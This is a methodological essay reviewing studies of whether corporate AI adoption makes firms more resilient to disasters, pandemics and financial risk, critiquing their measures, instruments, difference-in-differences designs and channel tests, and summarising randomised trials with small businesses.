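A researcher who stops counting after a week will judge Birch more resilient than Alder, but the ranking will reverse if the count runs for a month and reverse again if it runs for a year.

Outsiders rarely see a company's daily output, so many researchers use share prices instead. A share price depends on the profits investors expect, so it can fall on the first day by the full loss they foresee. If it rebounds a week later, investors may have been too pessimistic at first, and the company's factory may still be flooded. Share returns over a few days are therefore a better measure of the total damage investors expect than of the speed of recovery.

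### Disasters and American goods producers

Han and colleagues used share returns to study 3,137 listed US companies that produce, sell or transport goods, about 71% of them manufacturers. They looked at 141 natural disasters between 2010 and 2019, including 116 storms and 17 floods. For each company and disaster, they calculated:

Shock = severity of the disaster × share of the company's job postings in the affected counties

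Severity is a disaster's economic damage divided by that of Hurricane Sandy, the costliest disaster in the data. A company with all its postings in Sandy's path scores 1. If Marlow Pumps had two thirds of its postings in the path of a storm half as costly, it would score 0.33. Earlier researchers often looked only at where a company had its headquarters, so they missed damage to its factories in other states. The newer measure still treats every county affected by a disaster as equally damaged, so it doesn't distinguish between factories with major and minor damage in the same disaster.

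The AI variable is the percentage of a company's job postings over the previous year that asked for an AI skill. Han and colleagues then compared share returns in the seven trading days before each disaster, during it, and in the seven trading days after it:

Return = α × Shock + β × AI + γ × (Shock × AI) + controls + firm effect + disaster effect + e

Each period has its own α, β and γ. A negative α means that disasters hurt companies with no AI postings, and a positive γ means that the damage is smaller at companies with more AI.

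| Period | Return at a company with a shock of 1 and no AI | Change for each percentage point of AI postings |
|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| During | −0.55 | +0.24 |
| After | −0.27 | +0.13 |

The returns are in percentage points, and a chart in the paper labels them as daily. If they are daily, a company at the centre of a Sandy-sized disaster would lose about 2.2% of its value over four days, the median length. Few shocks were that severe. A mid-sized shock in the quarterly data was about 0.14, which implies a loss of about 0.3% over four days.

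Companies using AI did not already have better returns in the days before the disasters, which makes the result more credible. Han and colleagues also found no effect when they assigned the disasters random dates, and their estimates were similar when they analyzed storms and floods separately.

The benefit of AI was clearest in manufacturing and retail, and there was no sign of it in utilities or construction. Han and colleagues found no similar benefit for service companies or companies that invent AI. Disasters did not significantly reduce those companies' share returns in the first place, so AI had little to offset. AI also did not help goods producers in technological disasters such as cyberattacks and industrial accidents.

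### How much AI would cancel the loss?

On these figures, the loss during a disaster disappears when about 2.3% of a company's job postings are for AI jobs (0.551 ÷ 0.236). Han and colleagues put the level at 2.4% in their published abstract and say that such a company could recover approximately the full damage. "Recover" is slightly misleading, because the equation predicts that the company's shares would not fall behind at all.

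Later accounts make the threshold sound easier to reach. CUHK Business School's *Can AI help businesses weather any storm?*, which quotes one of the researchers, reports that companies "can fully recover quickly" at 2.4%. It also reports that the proportion of job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from about 8% to 16% over the decade, but those figures are the proportion of companies with at least one such advertisement. The average share of advertisements asking for AI skills was 0.79% in 2019, so the 2.4% threshold was about three times the average.

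At the 2019 average share of AI job postings, AI would offset about a third of the loss in market value. That average includes many companies with no AI postings. Among the 16% that had some, the average share was nearly 5%, which is above the break-even level, but a minority with very high shares probably accounts for much of it. A small company that advertises ten jobs reaches 10% with a single AI posting, whereas a large one with 50 AI postings out of 5,000 reaches only 1%. It would therefore also be an exaggeration to say that AI users in general recovered nearly all of their lost market value.

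The equation also predicts that a company with 5% AI postings would gain 0.63 points from being at the centre of a disaster. That could happen if its competitors suffered more, but it is hard to believe when all of the company's sites are in the path of the storm.

The break-even level also varies a lot with how the researchers measure the shock. Dividing the two coefficients in several of their checks gives these levels for the period during the disaster.

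| Measure of the shock | AI share of postings that cancels the loss |
|---|---|
| Location of job postings (main result) | 2.3% |
| Location of employees or sales | 5.1% to 5.6% |
| Insured damage only | 1.1% |
| Uninsured damage only | 1.3% |

The location of a company's employees arguably shows what a flood can damage better than the location of its vacancies does, and by that measure a company would need more than twice as much AI.

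A more serious problem appears when Han and colleagues lengthen the periods before and after the disaster. The results with nine days on each side are almost the same as with seven. With fourteen, the shares of companies without AI still fall, but the offset from AI shrinks from 0.24 to 0.04 during the disaster and from 0.13 to 0.02 afterwards. Neither smaller figure is distinguishable from zero. The margins of error are smaller with fourteen days than with seven, so extra noise does not explain the change. The large change in the estimate for the disaster period is also odd, because the length of that period stays the same.

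Investors may have marked down the shares of companies using AI less at first and then changed their minds, or the original result may depend on the choice of period. In either case, the study is much better evidence of an advantage over several days than of a lasting one.

### What the company accounts show

Han and colleagues found no clear effect of AI on companies' quarterly sales, costs or income when disasters struck. If AI helped companies keep working, some of the benefit should appear in these figures, but the disasters themselves had no statistically significant effect on sales or income. Quarterly accounts may be too coarse to show the disruption or any benefit from AI, because a factory that closes for a week can often make up the lost production later in the quarter.

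Inventory turnover (the cost of goods sold divided by average inventory) slowed less at companies with more AI, which is some evidence that AI helped them keep their stock moving. But this result appeared only when the researchers replaced each company's actual AI share with the share predicted by their instrument.

They then turned to a production function, an equation that relates a company's value added (its output minus the cost of materials and other inputs) to its labour and working capital:

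ln(value added) = a × ln(capital) + b × ln(labour) + other terms

Here a is the percentage rise in value added that goes with 1% more working capital, and b is the same for 1% more labour. Han and colleagues let both depend on the size of the shock and on the company's share of AI postings. In a quarter without disasters, 10% more working capital went with about 1.4% more value added. With a shock of 0.4, the increase was only about 0.5%, but it was almost 1% when the share of AI postings was one percentage point higher, so AI seemed to restore about half of the loss.

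They conclude that AI helps companies get more out of their labour and capital during a disaster. The equation cannot quite show this, because it includes the shock and AI only as multipliers of labour and capital. Suppose a storm cut value added by 5% at every company, regardless of how much labour or capital it had. The equation has no separate term for such a loss, so the loss would appear as a fall in a and b. Taken literally, the estimates also imply that extra working capital would reduce value added at a company with a shock of 1.

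So the result may mean only that value added held up better at companies with more AI. Even that is hard to reconcile with the simpler regressions, in which income did not hold up better at those companies.

The evidence on which jobs used AI is more persuasive. The effect on capital was about 0.08 when Han and colleagues counted only AI postings for managers, for supply-chain jobs or for jobs involving analysis and problem-solving. It was between 0.01 and 0.04, and not significant, for AI postings in the remaining jobs. Controlling for other IT skills, robotics, data analysis and cloud computing made little difference. One would expect these results if AI helped people predict late deliveries and decide how to respond.

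Han and colleagues give the example of Biogen, a drug company that used an algorithm trained on earlier disasters to forecast when Hurricane Maria would reach Puerto Rico. Biogen also set up a team to find the weak points in its supply chain, and its share price was above the pre-storm level within 15 days. The shares could have risen for other reasons. The job postings also do not show how most of the companies used their AI specialists, which the researchers call a major limitation.

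### Do companies short of money gain more?

CUHK Business School also reports that companies with limited budgets benefit more from AI in a crisis. This is based on comparisons by Han and colleagues, who split the sample in half by various financial ratios and estimated the production function for each half. The table shows how much AI offset the damage to labour productivity.

| Ratio used to split the sample | Lower half | Upper half |
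|---|---|---|
| Cash ÷ assets | 0.17 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Working capital ÷ operating expenses | 0.17 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Liabilities ÷ assets | 0.30 | 0.07 (not significant) |

The first two rows fit the claim, since companies with little cash or working capital benefited more. The third row does not fit, because companies with little debt benefited more, even though companies with a lot of debt usually find it harder to borrow more and the KZ index counts them as more constrained. For the productivity of capital, the benefit was almost the same whether a company had a lot of cash or a little. The paper also does not test whether the two halves differ significantly, and a gap between 0.17 and 0.12 could easily be chance.

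One of the researchers writes in an article for the University of Macau that underperforming companies nevertheless realised less of AI's potential, mainly because they had not made complementary investments such as staff training. This claim rests on a calculation that an extra worker added about a third less value at companies with little cash than at companies with a lot. The calculation covers workers in general, and the gap could exist even if neither group used AI.

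The evidence on complementary investments is also thin. An extra worker added only about 3% less value at companies that advertised fewer IT jobs than at those that advertised more. These comparisons do little to support the advice to train staff before relying on new software in an emergency, though the advice is sensible.

### Share prices in the pandemic

COVID-19 disrupted almost every company at once, unlike storms, which hit only some counties. El Moujahid, Murtinu and Sekerci (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and firm resilience*, found that companies that had adopted AI before the pandemic had higher share returns than other companies at the peak of the crisis. They also had less volatile shares, better operating performance and higher valuations. Machine learning accounted for most of the difference in returns, and neither a company's size nor its type of owner seemed to matter.

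The higher returns are surprising, given the evidence that companies that invest in AI have higher betas. If the market falls by 30%, a beta that is higher by 0.05 should lower a company's return by another 1.5 percentage points. Whatever helped AI adopters in 2020 must have outweighed any such effect.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues found higher volatility among Chinese adopters, but they measured it over five years rather than during a few weeks of panic.

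AI may not be the reason companies using it coped better with the pandemic, because lockdowns helped some technology companies. *Firm-Level Risk Exposures and Stock Returns in the Wake of COVID-19* examined how share prices reacted to pandemic news, using the risks that companies had described in earlier annual reports. Bad news lowered returns at companies exposed to travel, traditional shops, aircraft production and energy supply. It raised returns at companies exposed to e-commerce and web services, and at those supplying materials for semiconductors and cloud computing.

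Companies whose business suits a lockdown are probably more likely to use AI. Suppose that 60% of AI adopters but only 20% of other companies are in such businesses, and that AI has no effect on share prices. If shares in those businesses fall by 10% and all other shares fall by 40%, AI adopters lose 22% on average and other companies lose 34%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the difference in their types of business.

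El Moujahid and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, but the problem remains because the advantage of selling online grew suddenly in the same weeks as the crisis. Online shops and web services also use a lot of machine learning to recommend products and place advertisements, so the importance of machine learning does not settle the question either.

They found that companies with AI patents had higher returns whether or not they had adopted AI, which makes the technology explanation more plausible. If AI helped by improving a company's own forecasts and operations, a patent on technology the company did not use should have made little difference. Investors may have favoured the kind of company that invents such technology. A more convincing comparison would be between two grocers with the same share of online sales, only one of which used AI to manage its stock.

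*Artificial Intelligence and firm performance* (Ho, Gan and colleagues, 2022) compared stock indices of AI companies and conventional companies around four dates between 24 February and 18 May 2020. AI shares fell less in the first month of the pandemic and recovered faster as it entered its third month. The same doubt applies to these results, because an index of AI companies is likely to contain many technology firms, and comparing two indices does not separate the effect of using AI from the effect of demand for what those firms sell.

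### India's sudden lockdown

Payments reflect a company's daily business more directly than share prices do, and India has unusually good data on them. In March 2020, when the country had fewer than 500 active cases of COVID-19, the Indian government announced a national lockdown four hours before it took effect. Companies had no time to install AI in response. The same rules applied across the country and stopped nearly all non-essential business.

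Researchers had surveyed 3,099 workers in 106 occupations during the second half of 2019. They asked 23 questions about how well machine learning suited each person's main task, such as whether the task had measurable results and produced plenty of data. They averaged the answers for each occupation, then scored each sector based on its workers' occupations. They compared the payments each sector received through UPI, India's instant payment system, in roughly the three weeks before and the three weeks after the lockdown began.

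The total value of payments fell by 26% on average, and their number by 25%. In a sector whose AI exposure was one standard deviation above average, the value fell by 9 percentage points less, or about 17%.

Like the study of American bond spreads, this one measures exposure to AI rather than adoption. Many tasks that suit machine learning involve working with data on a computer, which people can often do from home. AI exposure still went with a smaller fall after the researchers allowed for each sector's IT equipment and how digital its products were. But neither factor directly measures how many employees could work from home, which may have mattered most in a lockdown.

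The 9-point result for a sector's own exposure is also less firm than it appears. When the researchers added the exposure of each sector's suppliers and customers, only the customers' exposure had a significant link with the value of payments. A packaging company, for example, may depend more on whether its customers are still trading than on its own software.

There is some evidence that companies did use AI to cope. The researchers found 47 examples in Indian business newspapers from March to October 2020, such as software that inspected damaged cars for insurers and systems that let oil companies maintain equipment remotely. But newspapers seldom report on software that failed to help, so the examples cannot show how common such successes were. The payments data cover only the first three weeks of the lockdown, so they measure how far business fell, not how well it recovered.

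### Resilience scores without a shock

Some researchers give every company a resilience score every year, whether or not it experienced a shock. These scores are convenient for panel regressions, but it is often doubtful that they measure resilience.

In research on Chinese listed companies from 2013 to 2023, those that used more AI words in their annual reports had higher scores for "innovation resilience". The score combines R&D spending as a share of assets, the number of R&D staff, the number of patent applications, and patent applications relative to R&D spending. It doesn't account for shocks such as floods, lockdowns or the loss of a supplier, so a company that hired more R&D engineers in a year without any shocks would still score higher.

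The explanation for this link has a similar weakness. The researchers argue that AI makes innovation more resilient by improving a company's "dynamic capabilities", its ability to absorb knowledge and adapt. They measure these capabilities partly by R&D spending and technical staff, which also make up close to half of the resilience score. The capabilities measure and the resilience score would therefore rise together even if adaptability had nothing to do with innovation.

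Xu, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Application and Resilience of Outbound Direct Investment*, come closer to a real measure, because they compare a company's foreign profits with what it could have expected. For each country in which a Chinese company has invested, they calculate:

Resilience = (actual change in profit − expected change) ÷ size of the expected change

The expected change assumes that profit in each country grows at the same rate as the company's total foreign profit. The company's overall score is the average of its country scores, weighted by how much it has invested in each country. In data on 500 listed companies from 2010 to 2023, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of AI words in the annual report was associated with a score 0.56 higher.

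However, the company's total foreign profits already include the effect of any shock. Suppose Marlow earns 10 million in Vietnam and 10 million in Mexico, with equal investments in both, and a pandemic halves its profits in each. Its total foreign profits fall by 10 million, so the expected loss in each country is 5 million. The actual loss is the same, so Marlow scores zero, as it would if it had grown steadily in both countries.

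A shock in one country can also produce an average score of zero. If only the Mexican profits halve, Marlow's total falls by a quarter, and the expected change in each country is a loss of 2.5 million. Mexico then scores −1 and Vietnam, where profits did not change, scores +1. A company that has invested in only one foreign country always scores zero, because its total equals its profit in that country.

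The score differs from zero mainly when a company's investments are spread across countries differently from its profits. A higher score may therefore mean that a company's largest investments did better than its smaller ones that year, which has little to do with surviving a crisis. Xu and colleagues also report 12,412 annual observations, although 500 companies over 14 years can provide at most 7,000.

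Their comparison of good and bad times is more relevant, because they found a stronger link with AI during economic downturns, which are at least real shocks. But the score still compares each company's results with its own total, so it would not show a downturn that hurt all of the company's foreign businesses equally.

### When the AI supplier fails

The disaster data end in 2019 and cover companies that were hiring their own AI specialists. A company that rents its AI can lose it if the supplier has an outage, changes the product or goes out of business. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board published a consultation report on AI in financial services. According to DWealth News' *Is AI Going to Crash Financial Markets?*, the board pointed to new operational dependencies and concentration risks, meaning that many firms may rely on the same few suppliers. It did not advise firms against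 adopting AI. Its warning concerns possible problems at financial firms, so it is weaker evidence than a record of losses would be.

Marlow recovered from its second flood in ten days instead of thirty because it had software that predicted late deliveries. Suppose the software runs on a supplier's servers, and Marlow has since let go of the staff who planned deliveries by hand. If a storm floods Marlow and also knocks out the servers, recovery takes forty days. AI would still shorten the average recovery as long as the servers failed in fewer than two thirds of floods, but Marlow's worst case would be forty days instead of thirty.

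The supplier could also fail when there is no flood. That would be a new kind of stoppage for Marlow, and on the same day it could also hit competitors and parts suppliers that use the same service. AI may be of little use in such a failure. The closest evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who found no sign that AI protected companies hit by cyberattacks or industrial accidents.

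## Can these results be read as cause and effect?

Suppose AI has no effect on any company. Healthy companies have a 1% chance of getting into financial distress, and weak ones have a 5% chance. Share volatility is 30% for bold companies and 20% for cautious ones. Of the companies that adopt AI, 80% are healthy and 60% are bold. Of the rest, 50% are healthy and 40% are bold.

Suppose AI adopters have a distress rate of 1.8%, compared with 3% for other companies, and an average volatility of 26%, compared with 24%. A researcher could report that AI lowers financial risk by cutting distress by 40%, and that it increases risk-taking because volatility is 8% higher, even if AI caused neither difference.

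### Healthier and bolder companies adopt first

Healthy companies and bold ones both appear more likely to adopt AI. Rech and colleagues found that Chinese companies that never received the exchanges' warning label adopted AI earlier and used more of it than companies that did. McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) found in a 2018 survey of 850,000 US firms that AI was more common among those with venture capital, recent innovations and strategies aimed at growth.

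Researchers can partly adjust for a company's health, because profits and debts appear in its accounts. Accounts don't show how bold a company is, so matching companies on them can't remove the influence of boldness. Firm effects can, but only if the company's boldness stays the same over time. Suppose Marlow Pumps appoints a new chief executive, who hires AI specialists and enters three foreign markets in the same year. The company's volatility then rises. In a regression with firm effects, the rise will appear to be an effect of AI, even if the foreign markets caused all of it.

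Researchers can check whether the outcome was already changing before adoption. Babina and colleagues ran a similar check and found that a high beta in 2010 did not predict later investment in AI. This makes it less likely that risky companies chose AI, but it does not rule out a chief executive who adopted AI and made other changes at the same time.

Digital skill causes a similar problem. McElheran and colleagues note that companies that use AI tend to be highly digitised already and to rely on cloud computing, so the researchers control for both cloud-based and in-house IT in all their analyses. Without such controls, researchers may attribute effects to AI that good databases would have produced without it.

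Industry effects help only if the industries are narrow enough. Chen and colleagues list manufacturing as a single category, which contains 64% of all observations. If their industry effects use the same categories, a cement manufacturer and a maker of surgical robots count as being in the same industry.

Yang (2026), in *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk*, finds lower crash risk at Chinese listed companies that wrote more about AI between 2015 and 2024. Yang included firm effects, then added separate effects for each industry and each city in each year, which remove the influence of any shock that hit a whole industry or city. The coefficient on AI barely changed, from −0.020 to −0.019. It was −0.024 when Yang instead controlled for digital patents, analyst coverage and three other traits.

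These are good checks, though digital patents are a weak measure of skills at a company that never files any. The study's summary statistics also contain errors. They list leverage as ranging from 0.001 to 0.999 with a standard deviation of 3.9, but a variable confined to that range can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5.

### Why lagging the AI variable is not enough

Some studies measure part of the outcome before the company adopted AI, as Chen and colleagues do with their five-year volatility window. Researchers usually fix this by starting the window after adoption. For a company that adopted AI in 2016, they could use returns from 2017 to 2021, but then the company has to survive until 2021 to enter the sample.

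Data from the years before adoption can still help test for selection. If companies that adopted AI in 2016 already had more volatile shares than non-adopters from 2011 to 2015, AI cannot have caused that earlier gap, and the size of the gap gives a rough idea of how much selection there is. Chen and colleagues do not report such a test.

They repeat their regressions with the previous year's AI adoption because risky companies may be the ones that choose AI. But using the previous year's adoption does not remove lasting differences between companies. Suppose a bold company has a volatility of 30% every year, a cautious one has 20%, and only the bold one adopts AI, in 2015. Comparing adoption in 2015 with volatility in either 2015 or 2016 gives the same gap of 10 percentage points.

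Chen and colleagues' estimate was 0.002 both with and without the lag. One would expect that if bold companies had always been more volatile, but also if AI had a lasting effect, so the test can't separate the two explanations. A lag is more useful against short-lived problems, such as a company freezing its hiring for a few months because it is short of cash.

### A storm may be random, but AI adoption is not

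Researchers can estimate fairly well how much damage a hurricane does to companies, because where it strikes doesn't depend on what software they use. Han and colleagues studied whether the damage is smaller at companies with more AI. But those companies chose to invest in AI, and Han and colleagues cite evidence that companies using AI tend to be larger and older, so any difference in damage might be due to size or age rather than AI.

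Suppose Marlow uses AI and has a second warehouse, while a competitor has neither. In ordinary weeks their share prices move alike, because the second warehouse hardly matters. When a storm floods both companies, Marlow's shares fall by 1% and the competitor's by 3%, and the difference is entirely due to the second warehouse.

Han and colleagues' checks on the days before the disasters and on random dates would detect companies that always do better, but not those with an advantage that matters only in a disaster, such as a warehouse of spare stock. A researcher could let the effect of a disaster depend on spare stock, insurance and size as well as on AI. That would help with traits that researchers can measure, but company accounts don't show how well managers handle a crisis.

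Han and colleagues tried to address this problem with an instrument based on each company's mix of tasks. The instrument works only if the task mix affects how a company copes with a disaster solely through AI adoption. That may not hold, because tasks that suit AI may also be easier to move to another site or do from home when the office is flooded.

### The instrument in the Chinese study of risk-taking

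Chen and colleagues used an index of how developed the digital economy is in a company's home province. They argue that companies in more digital provinces are more likely to adopt AI, and that a province's digital development affects companies' risk-taking only through AI adoption. They support the first claim with a regression but only assert the second.

In that regression, a one-unit higher index is associated with a 9.7 percentage point higher probability of adopting AI. A second regression estimates how volatility changes with the part of adoption that the index predicts. The estimate is 0.047, compared with 0.002 in the ordinary regression with the same controls.

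An effect of 0.047 is 77% of average volatility and almost twice the standard deviation of volatility across the sample. It is hard to believe that mentioning and using some AI in the 2010s could change the volatility of a company's shares that much.

The estimate also moved in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues worried that companies inclined to take risks might be more likely to adopt AI, which would make the ordinary estimate of 0.002 too high. A good instrument should then reduce the estimate, but theirs made it more than 20 times larger.

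A direct link between the index and volatility would explain this. With a large sample and an instrument that has other effects, the result is:

Estimate = true effect + (direct effect of the instrument ÷ its effect on adoption)

The direct effect is any change in volatility that the instrument causes without changing AI adoption. Dividing by 0.097 makes it about ten times larger. If the true effect of AI is 0.002, a direct effect of 0.0044 is enough to produce the published figure:

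0.002 + (0.0044 ÷ 0.097) ≈ 0.047

A direct effect of 0.0044 is only about 7% of average volatility. If AI had no effect at all, the direct effect would need to be slightly larger, at 0.0046.

Companies in a province one unit higher on the index have volatility about 0.0046 higher, which is the product of the two published results (0.097 × 0.047). This difference does not depend on any assumption about AI. Suppose there are 100 such companies, and the higher index leads about ten of them to adopt AI. The method assumes that those ten each become more volatile by 0.047 and the other 90 do not change. The average would be about the same if all 100 became more volatile by 0.0046 for reasons unrelated to AI.

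The second seems more likely. A highly digital province may have more people trading local shares on their phones, more start-ups challenging established companies, and easier online credit. Chen and colleagues control for the size of the provincial economy, but not for any of these.

Random errors in measuring AI adoption pull the ordinary estimate towards zero, and an instrument can correct for this, which is one defence of the larger figure. But to explain the whole gap between the two estimates, these errors would have to make up about 96% of the variation in measured adoption that remains after the controls, which would make the measure almost worthless.

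The 0.047 figure is also less certain than it looks. The sample has 16,614 observations, but the index has only one value for each province in each year. Mainland China has 31 provinces and equivalent regions, so ten years of data contain at most 310 different index values. Chen and colleagues don't report adjusting their margins of error for this.

McElheran and colleagues' estimate of the productivity loss in American factories also became many times larger when they used a reported shortage of AI skills as an instrument. The direction of the change makes more sense here, because selection had probably hidden some of the loss. But a factory that lacks AI skills may lack other skills too, and the same formula would magnify the effect of those other shortages.

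Yang's instrument multiplies the number of telephone lines per 10,000 people in a company's province in 2002 by the number of internet users nationwide each year. Yang argues that telephone lines from decades ago have "absolutely no possibility" of directly affecting crash risk today. The lines themselves probably don't, but provinces with many telephones in 2002 were mostly richer. If companies in rich provinces have since gained better auditors or more attentive investors, the estimated effect of AI on crash risk will include the effect of those auditors and investors.

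### China's AI pilot zones

Some researchers use a government policy in place of an instrument. China began creating AI pilot zones in 2019, starting with Beijing, and had 17 by December 2021, according to Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021). Yang and others use difference-in-differences to compare companies in cities with pilot zones to companies elsewhere.

The comparison is valid only if outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the zones. That is doubtful, because the government did not choose the cities at random. According to Xinhua's *China to build 20 new AI innovative development pilot zones* (2019), applicants needed strong science and education, a sound industrial base and clear support measures. Outcomes in such cities may have changed differently even without the zones. The pandemic also began within a year of the first zones, and it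 may have affected companies in Beijing and Shanghai differently from those in smaller cities.

*Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* examines a separate set of zones for applying AI. It shows that the chosen cities gained more AI companies and more robots after the policy began, and concludes that the policy is a credible outside shock. The figures suggest that the policy increased the use of technology, but they don't show that the chosen cities would have developed like the others without it.

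Staggered start dates add a statistical problem. *Xi'an to build AI innovation development pilot zone* (2020) reports that Xi'an, Chongqing, Chengdu and Jinan became pilot zones in March 2020, a year after Beijing. Suppose that becoming a zone raises the volatility of local companies by 1 point in the first year and another 2 points in the second, and that nothing else changes.

| Volatility of local companies | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
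|---|---|---|---|
| City that becomes a zone in year 2 | 20% | 21% | 23% |
| City that becomes a zone in year 3 | 20% | 20% | 21% |

A regression on these two cities, with city and year effects, gives an estimate of exactly zero because it combines two results that cancel out. In year 2, the earlier zone's volatility rose by 1 point more than the other city's, and the regression measures this correctly. In year 3, the later zone's volatility rose by 1 point, while the earlier zone's rose by 2 because the policy was still taking effect there. Comparing the two makes the later zone appear to have reduced volatility by 1 point.

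The bias is smaller when the data include many cities that never become zones, as in China. Researchers can avoid it by comparing each new zone only with cities that have not yet become zones, but this does not correct for how the government chose the cities.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of the policy, which involves much more than companies using AI. China's Ministry of Science and Technology, in its guidelines for setting up the zones, describes them as places to test institutions, policies and regulations. *Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship* also describes them as combining priority access to resources with mandated uses of AI.

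Researchers have credited AI zones of one kind or the other with many benefits. *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance* (2025) finds that companies got better environmental, social and governance ratings, partly because they could raise money more easily. Peng and Cai (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, find that cities became more resilient. If a city gets better flood defences and its companies get easier credit, those companies may recover faster from a flood and default less often even if they don't use AI.

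Other policies can also overlap with the zones. *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* controls for one of them, a low-carbon city programme, and its results hold. But this control can't separate the effect of AI in a pilot zone from the effects of whatever else the zone provides.

### Why channel tests say little about mechanisms

Many of these studies claim to show how AI affects risk. They estimate AI's effect on a channel, such as better internal controls, then estimate the channel's link with risk, and multiply the two. The result can be badly wrong even if companies are assigned AI at random.

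Suppose half of all companies, chosen at random, adopt AI, and that half of the companies with AI and half of those without it have a good board. AI and a good board each improve a company's internal controls by 1 point. A good board also reduces crash risk by 2 points, because its members ask difficult questions. Neither AI nor internal controls affect crash risk.

A researcher who can't observe board quality will find that AI improves controls by 1 point. Among companies with the same AI, those with controls 1 point better have crash risk 2 points lower, because they have the good boards. The researcher multiplies the two numbers and wrongly reports that AI reduces crash risk by 2 points through better controls. Because the total effect of AI is zero, the regression will also produce a 2-point increase in crash risk that AI supposedly causes in some other way.

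This example is close to a real case, because Yang tests internal controls and the efficiency of decisions as channels for crash risk. Chen and colleagues' test of perceived uncertainty has the same weakness, and perceived uncertainty also explains very little of their result. To show that a channel matters, researchers need something that changes the channel itself. For example, they could give some managers an accurate demand forecast, without any AI, and see whether those managers choose riskier projects.

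### Selective publication and policy-driven adoption

Journals tend to prefer significant results, and researchers may not write up the others, so the published literature exaggerates small effects. If the true effect of AI on volatility were equal to one standard error, the typical size of a study's random error, only about 17% of studies would find a significant increase, and their estimates would average about two and a half times the true effect. Those estimates would agree closely with one another, but all of them would be too high.

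Researchers in this field have many ways to find such results. They can measure AI by words, patents, job postings or spending, and risk by volatility, beta, crash risk or distance to default. They can also choose the years and the controls. Published estimates can be too large even if no one cheats, because a team may stop looking once it has a result that makes sense. Null results do appear in this literature, but the other results would be easier to judge if more researchers registered their choices before seeing the data.

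Most of the evidence on default and much of that on risk-taking comes from China, where companies may adopt AI for unusual reasons. Rech and colleagues write that government incentives have shaped adoption there as much as expected returns have, and that some companies may adopt AI for show or relabel existing work as AI. They add that subsidies are larger for invention patents than for other kinds, which helps explain why invention patents dominate the AI patent data.

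These incentives could distort the results in either direction. If Marlow renamed its old stock-control software "AI" to please a local official, its risk would not change, and including such companies would make AI's effect look smaller than it is. If it received a grant for the renaming, its finances would improve, and AI would look like the cause. Neither problem would arise with a company in Ohio that pays for its own AI because it expects a profit.

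### What randomised trials have found

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who gets AI, so healthy or bold companies can't select themselves into the group that uses it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports the best-known trial with small businesses, which took place in Kenya in 2023. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave about half of 640 entrepreneurs a business assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp.

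On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of it. Those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%, although that gain is significant only at the 10% level.

The difference between the two groups came from which advice they followed. It does not seem to come from the questions they asked or the advice they received. The researchers give the examples of cutting prices, which can hurt a business, and renting out new gaming accessories, which can help it. This supports the argument of Agrawal and colleagues that the value of a prediction depends on the judgment of the person using it.

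The trial also shows how spread out the results were. The table gives the standard deviation across businesses, in Kenyan shillings.

| Measure | With AI assistant | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue, before the trial | 48,598 | 45,428 | +7% |
| Monthly revenue, during the trial | 78,570 | 59,353 | +32% |
| Monthly profit, before the trial | 23,807 | 23,021 | +3% |
| Monthly profit, during the trial | 34,083 | 27,924 | +22% |

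The spread grew much more among businesses with the assistant, although average profit was almost the same in both groups. This is the most direct evidence that AI can widen the range of outcomes. It isn't conclusive, because a few very successful businesses can greatly affect a standard deviation, and the differences in weekly revenue and profit were smaller, at 8% and 14%.

A wider spread is also different from volatility. If half of all shops earn a steady 5,000 shillings a month and half a steady 15,000, the spread is wide but no shop's income is volatile. A wider spread also doesn't show that the entrepreneurs chose riskier projects, since they may have thought they were being cautious when they cut their prices. But an entrepreneur who doesn't know whether she is good at picking advice does face more risk if she uses the assistant.

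Otis and colleagues also tested seven possible channels, which they had registered in advance. The result for time management was significant on its own, with a 4% probability of arising by chance. When they corrected for running seven tests, that probability rose to 30%. Few of the studies of listed companies make this correction, and many run far more than seven tests.

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received access to leading AI models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. The trial therefore tests the value of knowing where to use AI, but can't show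 how start-ups without AI would perform.

The start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. The most successful tenth gained the most, so the spread in outcomes seems to have grown mostly at the top. This pattern resembles the model in which better prediction makes payoffs more variable without adding losses.

Their demand for outside capital was also 39.5% lower. This matters for research on financing constraints because a company that needs less outside money may end up with less debt even if lenders treat it no better than before. A researcher looking at its accounts could easily confuse a lower need for money with better treatment by lenders. But the programme lasted ten weeks, and start-ups that postpone raising money for a few months may still need it later.

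Trials with managers have mostly measured forecasts. In the experiment by Parra-Moyano and colleagues on Nvidia's share price, managers consulted either ChatGPT or their peers. No group worked alone, so part of the difference between the two groups may come from the peers' caution. The managers who used ChatGPT may also have picked up its biases. In the December 2025 version of *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, language models' forecasts assumed that recent trends in share prices would continue and were too optimistic on average. The managers did not have to invest anything, so the experiment can't show whether they would have taken more risk.

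More evidence on small firms should come soon. The registered trial *AI Adoption* was due to hold workshops for 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms in December 2025 and then give some of them a year of free AI tools, with or without consulting. Its planned outcomes include revenue, new products and staff numbers, but no measure of risk.

### From small firms to large ones

These trials can't show how AI affects the risk of a listed company. A Kenyan shop has no share price, so its beta and distance to default can't be calculated. Its owner also makes the decisions and bears the losses, whereas the theory that AI makes managers bolder assumes that managers fear for their careers while shareholders bear most of the risk. It's also hard to imagine 500 listed companies letting researchers decide at random which of them may use AI for five years.

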